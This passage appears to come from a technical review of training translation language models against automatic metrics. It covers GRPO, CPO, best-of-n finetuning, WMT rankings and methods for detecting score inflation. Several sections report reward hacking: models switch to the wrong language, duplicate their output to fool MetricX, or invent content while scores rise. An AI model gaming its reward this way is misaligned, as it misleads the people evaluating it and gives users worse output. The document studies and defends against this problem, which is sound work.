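The training method also matters. With COMET-QE-MQM as the reward, RAFT without checks raised the BLEURT score of high-resource NLLB by 7.7 points. When He and colleagues used minimum risk training with the same model and metric, the reward rose but translation quality declined. Adding a penalty for the same faults did not stabilize the training.

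The evidence is strongest for validity checks, because the RAFT runs with and without them were otherwise identical. *Mending the Holes* confirms that they matter for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, where a language check cut wrong-language output from 92% to 4%. The same researchers also tried a single round of finetuning on the best of 32 candidates, with checks on language and on how well the words of the source and translation match. A version of BLEU rose from 17.3 to 18.8, averaged over 1,414 translation directions. They did not run this round without the checks, so it is unknown whether one round is enough for such faults to spread.

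## Do reinforcement learning and preference training overfit the metric more?

Two studies have compared reinforcement learning and preference training with finetuning on the best-scoring outputs, using the same metric for both. Reinforcement learning and preference training raised scores on learned metrics more than finetuning did, often two to three times as much. Scores on metrics that compare the wording with a reference rose less, and for some languages they fell. These methods clearly optimise the metric harder, but it is less clear that they overfit it more, because neither study included human ratings of both versions.

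### How GRPO uses the scores

Unlike finetuning on the best sample, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) learns from every sample. For each source sentence, the current model produces a group of translations, eight in the experiments of *Mending the Holes*. The metric gives each translation a reward, r, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

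Training raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. The updated model then generates the next batch of samples.

Suppose four translations score 80, 82, 84 and 90. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. If they had scored 80.0, 80.2, 80.4 and 81.0, the advantages would be the same. GRPO therefore weights tiny differences in score as heavily as large ones when it updates the model, even if the tiny ones are only metric error.

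GRPO has no ceiling like the factor of n in a single round of selection, because each update builds on the last. It usually includes a penalty of β times the KL distance from the original model, but the penalty can be very weak. If the spread of rewards stayed the same, training to the very end would lead to roughly

P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) × e^(A/β)

where P₀ is the original model's probability. With β = 0.01, as in *Mending the Holes*, a translation one standard deviation above average would become e¹⁰⁰ times as probable relative to an average one. In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates limit the selection pressure long before that.

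### How preference training uses the scores

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) train on pairs of translations of the same source. The metric decides which translation is the chosen one, y₊, and which is the rejected one, y₋. CPO minimises

L = −log σ(β × log [P(y₊ | x) / P(y₋ | x)]) − log P(y₊ | x)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second term is the ordinary finetuning loss on the chosen translation. The first rewards the model for widening the gap between the two. DPO has only a term of the first kind, and it measures both probabilities relative to the original model.

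The ordinary loss is lowest when the model reproduces the chosen translations. The preference term never reaches its minimum, so the model can always lower it by making the rejected translation less probable. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the term still pushes with more than half its initial strength when the chosen translation is 22,000 times as probable as the rejected one. The term doesn't determine which other translations gain the probability that the rejected one loses. If the metric scores short translations slightly higher, finetuning makes the model's translations about as short as the chosen examples, but preference training can make them even shorter.

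On the other hand, developers often create the preference pairs only once, before training, so the model can't find new faults in the metric by sampling, as it can with GRPO.

### Preference training against finetuning

CPO adds one term to finetuning, so researchers can measure that term's effect by leaving it out. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues did this in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024). They used ALMA-13B-LoRA, a language model adapted for translation, and about 20,000 sentence pairs between English and five other languages, in both directions.

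In one version, the candidates were 50 samples from the model itself. In another, they were one translation each from the model, GPT-4 and a human translator. The selection metric was usually xCOMET-QE, which is xCOMET without a reference. The table shows changes from the starting model on the WMT 2022 texts, for translation out of English, with the selection metric in bold.

| Candidates | Training | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
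|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples | Finetuning | **+0.26** | +0.37 | −0.08 |
| Own samples | CPO | **+0.78** | +1.74 | −0.47 |
| Model, GPT-4 and human | Finetuning | **+0.47** | +0.50 | +0.79 |
| Model, GPT-4 and human | CPO | **+0.84** | +2.43 | −1.80 |
| Model and GPT-4 | Finetuning | +0.08 | −0.21 | **+1.08** |
| Model and GPT-4 | CPO | −1.08 | −1.80 | **+1.62** |

With the model's own samples, CPO raised the selection metric three times as much as finetuning did and lowered chrF slightly more. With the mixed candidates, CPO clearly lowered chrF and reduced BLEU from 28.3 to 25.6, whereas finetuning raised BLEU to 28.9.

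chrF and BLEU also penalise good rewording, so these drops don't prove that the translations got worse. The reference-based MetricX improved from 1.83 to 1.64 error points with CPO, and to 1.77 with finetuning. But MetricX may share errors with xCOMET-QE and CometKiwi.

The last two rows avoid part of this problem because chrF was the selection metric and both learned metrics were held out. CPO gained more on chrF than finetuning did but lost far more on the two learned metrics. This is the study's clearest sign that CPO overfits more, although chrF is a much cruder metric than the ones developers normally optimise.

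Translation into English showed no such conflict. CPO on the model's own samples raised xCOMET-QE by 1.55 points and chrF by 0.99, and both gains were about twice those from finetuning.

The choice of candidates also mattered. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the human translations from the mixed set and selected with xCOMET-QE, CPO raised chrF by 1.18 points for translation out of English instead of lowering it, so the preference term alone doesn't explain the earlier drop. Human translations differ from machine output in many ways, and CPO may have learned to exaggerate those differences.

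A wider gap between the chosen and rejected translations didn't always help, even on the selection metric. The team built nine sets of pairs from the model's own samples, and the resulting models scored between 90.4 and 91.3 on xCOMET-QE. In the best set, the chosen translations scored about 5% above the model's normal output and the rejected ones about 10% below it. Very bad rejected translations were less useful, perhaps because the model can learn to avoid them without improving its ordinary output.

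All of these results come from automatic metrics. Professionals rated translations in Uhlig and colleagues' study of preference training, but they didn't rate any from a finetuned version of the model for comparison.

### GRPO against finetuning

*Mending the Holes* similarly compares the model finetuned on the best of 32 samples, described earlier, with one trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO). Both models started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a language model that covers over 100 languages, and used the same reward, WALAR, which combines the QE version of MetricX with checks on language and word alignment.

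The table gives averages over up to 1,414 translation directions. The researchers gave the worst possible MetricX and xCOMET scores to output in the wrong language. The metric spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU.

| Model | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.42 | 64.97 | 17.27 |
| Finetuned on the best of 32 | 6.70 | 67.27 | 18.82 |
| Trained with GRPO | 5.40 | 71.34 | 19.49 |

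GRPO improved both learned metrics 2.8 times as much as finetuning did, but spBLEU only 1.4 times as much, so it gained about half as much spBLEU per point of MetricX. For translation into English, GRPO scored higher than the finetuned model on xCOMET but slightly lower on spBLEU (32.56 against 32.78).

This pattern could reflect more score inflation under GRPO, real improvements that spBLEU can't detect, or diminishing returns as the translations get better. The two versions also differed in how many samples they used and how often they updated the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training rule.

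The result does fit He and colleagues' experiments, where minimum risk training did worse than RAFT with the same metric and starting model.

### The holes that WALAR closes

Without the checks, GRPO exploited several flaws in MetricX, including its failure to penalise output in the wrong language, described earlier. In one example, the model had to translate an English sentence about a doorbell company into Chinese. MetricX predicted only 0.66 error points for an English paraphrase, compared with 3.70 for a Chinese version with invented details.

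A smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to write its translation twice in every output, which exploited a fault in MetricX. The input to MetricX is the source, the translation and any reference joined together. The researchers think MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly. Larger models didn't learn to do this.

The WALAR reward is −25 for any translation in the wrong language. For the rest, it is

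r = MetricX score + 20 × F₁

The MetricX score here runs from −25 to 0, and higher is better. F₁ combines the share of translated words that match a source word and the share of source words that match a translated word. Invented content lowers the first share, and omissions lower the second. But a model can raise F₁ by copying words from the source, so the researchers added a second language detector to find passages in another language.

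They trained LLaMAX3 with each part of the reward added in turn. The human references averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Average length in tokens | xCOMET | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 83 | 67.6 | 17.3 |
| MetricX only | 40 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| MetricX and language check | 79 | 71.9 | 13.0 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 65 | 71.3 | 19.5 |

With only the language check, xCOMET rose by more than four points while spBLEU fell by more than four. The researchers attribute the drop to invented or redundant content. Length can't fully explain it, because the untrained model wrote slightly longer translations and still had a higher spBLEU. Adding word alignment raised spBLEU above its starting value, and xCOMET was only slightly lower than with the language check alone.

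They also used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20 for word alignment, because they feared the learned metrics might be inflated. This is sensible, but it makes spBLEU a weaker held-out metric for the finished model.

Native speakers checked this remedy by comparing translations from before and after training for two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and saw no difference in 34%, which leaves 24% for the original. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 39% and 10%. The training therefore improved these translations, but the evaluators didn't see translations from the model finetuned on the best of 32 or from the models trained without the checks.

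### When one reward drowns out another

Adding rewards together creates a further problem, which Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed. GRPO normally sums the rewards before it calculates the advantage, so the reward that varies most has the greatest influence. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost nothing from the first reward. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up, which makes both correlations 0.71.

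The team trained three language models of about three billion parameters to produce accurate and readable translations. BLEURT measured accuracy, and a separate program measured readability. The worst failures came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When asked for easy Japanese, its GRPO-trained version wrote plain English, which scored 0.99 out of 1 on Japanese readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

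The English–Chinese results for the same model were similar. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

| Training | Output not in Chinese | BLEURT | Preferred by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 0.69 | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty for other languages | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |
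| MO-GRPO with the penalty | 0.6% | 0.71 | 74.0% |

The model exploited the readability score here, not the quality metric. The drop in BLEURT reflected the problem, but BLEURT had too little influence on training to prevent it.

Larger groups made GRPO's imbalance worse. In English–Japanese experiments with another model, Sarashina, increasing the group size from two to six samples raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.67 to 0.64. With MO-GRPO, both scores stayed nearly constant.

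A simple language penalty helped almost as much as normalising the rewards. Normalisation also can't help when a faulty quality metric is the only reward. Ichihara and colleagues used only automatic evaluation, so no human ratings support either remedy.

### Adding BLEU to the reward

BLEU is a poor measure of quality, but a model can't easily raise it by writing in the wrong language or inventing content. Two teams used it to restrain a learned reward.

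In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that reason in writing before they translate. They report that when the quality reward came only from COMET or CometKiwi, it kept rising while BLEU fell rapidly. The model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, and the reward could still rise because both keep the output close to the source's general meaning.

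The evidence for this failure is a training curve and the researchers' description of the output. In the caption to the same figure, they write that translation quality improved under every reward, so the size of the problem is unclear. When they used the sum of BLEU and COMET as the reward, both metrics rose together. That is encouraging, but BLEU was no longer an independent check once it was part of the reward. Two of the three metrics in the study's main quality score, BLEU and COMET, were training rewards.

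### Retraining the reward model

*RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied the translation of Chinese–English video subtitles. Its reward model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, the model to be improved, and did so with 99.5% accuracy. It did not learn from human quality ratings.

During GRPO, the reward rose steadily, but the model began to translate text that wasn't in the source. It ended up worse than a version finetuned on GPT-4o's translations of the same subtitles. Li and colleagues argue that the reward model was trained only on the original model's mistakes, so it couldn't detect the new ones that appeared during GRPO.

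To address this, they retrain the reward model after each round of GRPO. They collect new translations from the current model, label them as the weaker side, and train the reward model to distinguish them from the strong translations. They keep some examples from earlier rounds in the data so that the reward model can still detect the old mistakes.

On subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating of the translations rose from 3.13 before training to 3.26 after the first round. A single retraining of the reward model raised it to 3.68, above the finetuned version's 3.46. A third round lowered it to 3.53, although the CometKiwi score rose again. GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge because the training used its translations as the standard.

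For news translation, the team also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. The table shows the English–Chinese results.

| Round | BLEU, without BLEU prediction | CometKiwi, without BLEU prediction | BLEU, with BLEU prediction | CometKiwi, with BLEU prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5 | 65.4 | 31.5 | 65.4 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 69.1 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 70.8 | 38.6 | 69.7 |
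| 3 | 30.1 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 72.6 |

Without BLEU prediction, BLEU fell in the second and third rounds while CometKiwi rose, so retraining the reward model didn't keep the two metrics moving in the same direction. The fall in BLEU may partly reflect freer wording. With BLEU prediction, both metrics rose in every round. These comparisons use automatic scores, so they can't show which version people would prefer.

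### Reinforcement learning at a larger scale

Google's TranslateGemma combines several of these safeguards. After the finetuning described earlier, the team applied reinforcement learning with five rewards, according to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*:

- MetricX-24-QE
- AutoMQM, a language model trained on MQM ratings to mark individual errors
- chrF, measured against the selected Gemini translations
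- a language model that marks passages a native speaker wouldn't write
- a general reward model for abilities such as reasoning and following instructions

AutoMQM and the naturalness model penalize particular words, so training can discourage an error without discouraging the rest of the sentence. The team also rescaled MetricX and chrF to give the rewards similar ranges. This precaution is simpler than MO-GRPO's, and rewards with similar ranges can still vary by different amounts.

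MetricX scores improved for all 55 language pairs in the automatic evaluation, and human ratings of the largest model mostly improved too. A comparison between models of different sizes looks less favourable. The MQM column in this table is the unweighted average of the ten published scores.

| Model | MetricX, 55 pairs (lower is better) | COMET-22, 55 pairs | MQM, 10 pairs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
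| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.43 |
| TranslateGemma, 12 billion parameters | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.94 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion parameters | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.85 |

Both metrics rank the smaller TranslateGemma above the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The translators scored it worse than Gemma 3 in seven of the ten language pairs, better in two and the same in Swahili. For Serbian, its error score was 15.8, compared with 10.4 for Gemma 3.

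This is what we would expect if training had inflated the smaller model's scores. COMET-22 wasn't one of the rewards, but it was wrong in the same way as MetricX, perhaps because both metrics miss the same translation errors. But part of the disagreement may come from the test texts. The metric scores came from one collection in 55 language pairs, while the translators rated news, social media posts and book chapters from another. The smaller model may handle book chapters particularly badly.

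The human evaluation also left out the original 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The smaller TranslateGemma may still be much better than the model it started from, even though it is worse than the larger one.

The team didn't publish human ratings of the models after finetuning but before reinforcement learning. Those ratings would show how much each stage contributed to any inflation.

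## Can other automatic metrics detect the overfitting?

Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually select translations with one metric and evaluate the model with another. This works only if the two metrics have nothing in common beyond their agreement with people. Pombal and colleagues point out that studies often leave this assumption unstated, and they doubt that it holds for translation, because most metrics have similar architectures and training data.

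The earlier example with chance errors shows what happens when it fails. Metric A picks the best of 256 candidates, and metric B then evaluates the picks. Each score is the true quality Q plus an error, E_A or E_B, and the errors are independent of Q. If selection raises A's score by s, B's score rises on average by

s × (var(Q) + cov(E_A, E_B)) / (var(Q) + var(E_A))

With all the variances at 1, selection raised A by 4.0 points and the true quality by 2.0. If the two errors are independent, B also rises by 2.0 and measures the improvement correctly. If they have a correlation of 0.5, B rises by 3.0, which is 50% more than the true improvement. That is still less than A's gain, so a developer might wrongly conclude that B is not inflated.

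The correlation between two metrics' scores doesn't measure how many errors they share. On English–Chinese translations, Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET-22 and BLEURT, 0.67 between COMET-22 and chrF, and 0.56 between COMET-22 and CometKiwi. COMET-22 thus correlates more with chrF, which isn't a learned metric, than with CometKiwi, which was trained on the same human ratings. But scores also correlate because good metrics all track quality, and because some metrics use the same reference translation. Measuring the correlation of the errors alone requires human ratings.

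### Filtering training data with different metrics

Pombal and colleagues use "metric interference" for cases where a metric influences a model's output and the same or a related metric then evaluates that output. They first studied this by filtering training data. From 10 million existing sentence pairs, they picked 80,000 at random and 80,000 with each of three QE metrics, then trained a copy of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on each set. The table gives the English–Chinese results, with each metric's score for the model trained on its selection in bold.

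| Training pairs picked by | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.16 |
| xCOMET-QE | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 | 77.51 | 24.16 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | **73.81** | **2.44** | 78.74 | 23.07 |

The remaining bold figure, 73.81, is the highest xCOMET-QE score of any model trained on another metric's picks.

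Each metric was highest for the model trained on data filtered with that metric, but most of the gain also appeared with other filters. CometKiwi rose by 5.20 points with its own filter and by 4.29 with MetricX's, even though the two filtered sets shared only about 3% of their combined pairs. BLEU also rose with every filter, which suggests that the models improved, although nobody rated their translations.

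The preference for a metric's own picks didn't appear in the other three language pairs, where the model trained on CometKiwi's picks scored best on almost every metric, including xCOMET-QE and MetricX-QE. For German–English, the model trained on MetricX-QE's picks had 7.34 error points on MetricX-QE itself, compared with 5.77 for CometKiwi's model and 5.94 for the model trained on random picks. How well a metric filtered the data evidently mattered more than which metric scored the models.

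The sentence pairs came from OPUS, a public collection of translated texts, not from Gemma, so this isn't self-training. A model trained on its own output learns only from what it can already produce, so the share of real improvement could be quite different.

### When the metric picks the final translations

The distortion was stronger when a metric chose the final output. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations per source from Tower-v2-7B and used MBR decoding to pick one. These scores are again for English–Chinese, with the selection metric in bold.

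| Decoding | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | **88.38** | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | **74.33** | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

The answer depends on which held-out metric is used. In one language pair, MBR decoding with COMET-22 raised CometKiwi and MetricX scores but lowered BLEURT slightly and chrF a lot. In the other three pairs, BLEURT also rose, so all the learned metrics improved and only the word-matching ones fell.

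To find out which sentences cause the disagreement, the team compared two ways of improving on the greedy translations. The first was to use a larger model, Tower-v2-70B, without any metric, and COMET-22 and chrF then moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. The second was MBR decoding with COMET-22. The two metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences, but for about a third, COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Sentences whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost two COMET points on average. This pattern is hard to see in an average over the whole test set because the two metrics agree on most sentences.

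MBR decoding with BLEURT shifted COMET-22 in the same way, but less, although COMET-22 was not used in the selection. Part of both shifts may be due to chrF, which penalises good rewording.

Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human ratings from WMT 2024. They compared both GPT-4 and Tower-v2-70B against four systems that hadn't used COMET. Tower used COMET-22 for MBR decoding. For the same lead over those four systems in human ratings, Tower had a larger lead in COMET-22 than GPT-4 did. This supports the earlier result, but GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than their decoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

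### Tower at WMT 2024

That Tower system ranked first in all 11 language pairs at WMT 2024 according to the automatic metrics, but not according to people. Pombal and colleagues checked whether a different metric would have corrected the ranking. They used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which averages the following over pairs of systems:

1 − |p_H − p_M|

Here p_H is the p-value from a test of whether people prefer the first system to the second, and p_M is the p-value from a test of whether the metric scores the first system higher. SPA is close to 1 if human ratings and metric scores support the same order equally strongly, and close to 0 if they strongly support opposite orders. The table covers only the comparisons of Tower with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

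| Metric | English–Czech | English–Russian | English–Japanese | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (selection metric) | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.301 | 0.218 |
| MetricX | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.301 | 0.212 |
| chrF | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.699 | 0.788 |

COMET-22 scored Tower above the three language models for all four language pairs. People also preferred Tower for Czech and Russian, but mostly did not for the other two pairs. MetricX produced practically the same results as COMET-22 for all four, so replacing the selection metric with MetricX would have changed nothing. chrF mostly produced the opposite results, so it tended to match people's judgments only where COMET-22 did not. A fall in chrF is therefore a reason to check the translations, but it can't show whether they got worse.

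### The rankings of 2025

In 2025, WMT's organisers combined five scores into an automatic ranking, AutoRank. Three came from the learned metrics MetricX-24, xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The other two came from the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, which judged the translations using a prompt called GEMBA. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that even this mixture may be biased, because learned metrics correlate with each other and some teams had used GEMBA to train their systems.

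The warning proved right for Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led the automatic ranking but not the human one. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using as rewards xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA run with a different language model. In the final results, Kocmi and colleagues give each system a range of ranks, since small differences may be due to chance. The table lists the best rank in Shy's range for the 15 human-judged pairs in which it led AutoRank. These ranks count the human translation as a system.

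| Best possible human rank | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | English–Italian, English–Korean |
| 2 | English–Chinese, English–Czech, English–Russian, English–Serbian, Czech–Ukrainian |
| 3 or 4 | English–Ukrainian, Czech–German, Japanese–Chinese |
| 5 or 6 | English–Estonian, English–Icelandic, English–Maasai |
| 8 | English–Japanese |
| 11 | English–Egyptian Arabic |

People preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro overall and put it in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. But in 10 pairs, Shy was the best entry in its category, which was for models of at most 20 billion parameters trained on public data. This looks more like score inflation than divergence, although only human ratings from before and after Shy's training could confirm that.

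Egyptian Arabic is the exception. The table compares Shy with three general language models.

| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | 7.6 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| Command A | 0.533 | 0.238 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

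The organisers note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that QE metrics would probably miss. All three learned metrics scored Shy far above the other systems. GPT-4.1, whose prompt named the target language, scored it only 5 to 10 points below the others. The annotators' ratings on a shared set of texts correlated at 0.96, so the low human score isn't due to one strict rater.

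AutoRank also determined which systems people judged. The organisers could afford human evaluation for only about 18 systems per language pair and chose them by AutoRank, giving priority to the smaller models. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result, so a system with an inflated score could have taken a better one's place in the human evaluation.

### Language models as judges

Results from WMT 2026 suggest that the older learned metrics have become less useful for comparing systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan Team, reprints each metric's agreement with human scores over eight language pairs, measured as soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). Over all the systems, Gemini 3.6 Flash, used as a judge, reached 0.92, compared with 0.89 for chrF, 0.86 for COMET-22, 0.82 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.72 for the 2022 version of CometKiwi.

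chrF may lead COMET-22 because more developers now optimise their systems for learned metrics. The references may also contribute to the lead. According to WMT (2026), they were machine translations that people had post-edited or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed, so their wording may be closer to the systems' output than that of a translation written from scratch.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to selection. For each source paragraph, they took eight translations by different WMT 2025 systems and ranked them with metrics and judges. A random choice would pick the translation with the highest human rating 12.5% of the time. For English–Chinese, the six learned metrics picked it 14% to 18% of the time, and GPT-5.4, which compared the translations in pairs, picked it 20% to 22%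 of the time. For English–Russian, GPT-5.4 picked it about 36% of the time.

Part of this apparent failure comes from noise in the human ratings. In the WMT 2025 evaluation, the correlation between annotators on shared texts was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.36 for English–Russian. Even a perfect metric couldn't closely match ratings that vary so much. But the judges matched the same ratings much better, so noise can't explain all of the failure.

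*North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on its translation model, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge because xCOMET and MetricX no longer agree well enough with human judgments. A judge that wasn't used in training is a useful held-out metric, but it is no longer held out once developers use it to select translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues chose their final WMT 2026 translations with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so scores from a related Gemini model could be inflated too.

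Pombal and colleagues had seen this with Prometheus 2, an open judge model. For Chinese–English, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET-22 fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. InstructScore, another judge based on a language model, also rose slightly, possibly because the two metrics are related.

A judge can score consistently and still be biased. In the Hunyuan Team's test, ten scores from its own judge for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the scores of ten human annotators. But a judge that overrates a certain kind of translation will do so in every run, so averaging the runs won't remove the error.

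### Predicting what the score should have been

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human ratings. It replaces the selection metric's score with the score that the other metrics would lead one to expect:

1. Collect translations that the selection metric didn't influence, such as the same model's greedy output.
2. Score them with the selection metric and with several others.
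3. Train a small model to predict the selection metric's score from the other scores. The team used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
4. Score the translations under test with the other metrics, and use the model's prediction as the corrected score.

Suppose greedy translations with a certain combination of chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores usually score 86 on COMET-22. If MBR decoding with COMET-22 picks a translation with the same combination but a COMET-22 score of 89, its corrected score is 86.

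On the WMT 2024 data, the correction hardly changed the accuracy of the rankings. Over all comparisons involving Tower, SPA was 0.8277 with uncorrected COMET-22 and 0.8278 with MINTADJUST. When Tower was compared with the strongest language models, the correction raised SPA from 0.678 to 0.685. For Japanese–Chinese, SPA on those comparisons reached only 0.27, so the corrected scores were still mostly wrong about Tower.

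Other versions did better, including one that used only reference-based metrics and learned from every other system's translations, which reached an SPA of 0.866 over all comparisons. Pombal and colleagues found this version by trying many on the same test data, so it might not do as well on new data. All the results also concern one system that used one selection metric.

The corrected score depends only on the other metrics, so if they all overrate the same invented detail, the corrected score will also be too high. In the example with metrics A and B, a system whose 3.0-point gain on B came partly from such overrating would get the same corrected score as one whose translations were truly 3.0 points better.

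### Correcting a metric with human ratings

A small set of human ratings can remove this bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to machine translation. People rate both systems' translations of a random sample of the texts, and a metric scores both systems on all of them. The estimated difference in human-judged quality is

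D + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

D is the average difference in human scores on the rated texts. M_rated and M_unrated are the average differences in metric scores on the rated and unrated texts, and λ converts metric points into points on the human scale.

Suppose that a developer compares a model before and after self-training on 1,000 sentences, of which professionals rate 100. On those 100, training lowered the MQM error score by 0.50 points and raised the metric by 4.0. On the other 900, the metric rose by only 3.0. The rated sentences were apparently ones where training helped more than usual, so 0.50 is probably too high. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is

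0.50 + 0.2 × (3.0 − 4.0) = 0.30

Overfitting to the metric doesn't bias this estimate. If the metric overrated every translation by the trained model by another 2 points, both metric averages would rise by 2, and the difference between them would stay the same. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however poor the metric is. The choice of λ affects only the precision, which is best at

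λ = cov(D, M) / ((1 + L/U) × var(M))

where D and M now stand for the differences on single sentences, L is the number of rated sentences and U the number of unrated ones. In the example, let the human differences have a standard deviation of 4 and the metric differences one of 9, with a correlation of 0.5. The best λ is then 0.2.

The estimate in this example is imprecise. Human ratings alone would give a standard error of 4/√100 = 0.40, and adding the metric reduces it only to 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.0, so the translations may have become worse. When there are many unrated sentences, the method reduces the number of ratings needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation, which is 25% here, so reaching a standard error of 0.1 would take about 1,200 rated sentences instead of 1,600.

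Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They hid most of the human ratings, estimated the differences between systems and compared the estimates with the full ratings. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the visible human ratings alone.

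The saving in human ratings would probably be smaller for a model trained on the metric's picks. It depends on how closely differences in metric scores match differences in human ratings, and selecting outputs by the metric distorts that relation. A held-out metric should therefore save more ratings than the selection metric, though either gives an unbiased estimate.

The method also fails if someone chooses the rated sentences because they are interesting instead of choosing them at random. With few rated sentences, the usual significance test can find differences too often, and the researchers suggest a permutation test as more reliable. Both systems should translate the same sentences, because using different ones increased the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

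### A testing procedure

These results suggest the following test for a model trained on its own metric-selected output:

1. **Separate the roles of the metrics.** Any metric that picked training examples, chose between saved versions of the model or set the weight of a reward counts as a selection metric. Reserve at least one learned metric and one language-model judge for evaluation, preferably with different training data and from different developers.
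2. **Train a control.** Finetune a second copy of the original model on random candidates from the same pools, for the same number of steps.
3. **Translate the same unseen texts** with the original model, the control and the trained model, using the decoding method that users will get. Include several kinds of text. If training has several rounds, keep the output of each, because quality can peak early. If a metric will also select the final output, test that combination separately, since repeating the selection did harm in some of the earlier experiments.
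4. **Look for obvious faults.** Check the language and the length, and search for repeated passages, copied source text and changed numbers or names. These checks need no raters and can reveal a collapse that a learned metric misses, as when COMET-22 rose while a model drifted into the wrong language.
5. **Compare the metrics sentence by sentence.** Use a larger model that had no metric-based training as a yardstick, as Pombal and colleagues did. If the selection metric rises more for the trained model than for the larger one at the same gain on the held-out metric, its scores are probably inflated.
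6. **Have professionals rate a random sample.** The same person should judge all the versions of a sentence without knowing which model produced them. Set the sample size by the smallest difference that matters, and use the held-out metric to make the estimate more precise.
7. **Read the sentences on which the metrics disagree most.** They are the likeliest to reveal a new kind of error, but keep them out of the average because they aren't a random sample.

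A developer can stop after step 4 if the model has clearly collapsed, but good metric scores don't justify stopping, because the metrics may all make the same error. Raters found more errors in Gemini's QE-reranked translations even though two held-out metrics scored them higher.

Human ratings are also needed to determine how much a model has improved, and to evaluate languages or varieties that the metrics barely cover, such as Egyptian Arabic. The ratings must be of the trained model's own output, because ratings of older systems can't reveal errors that those systems never made.
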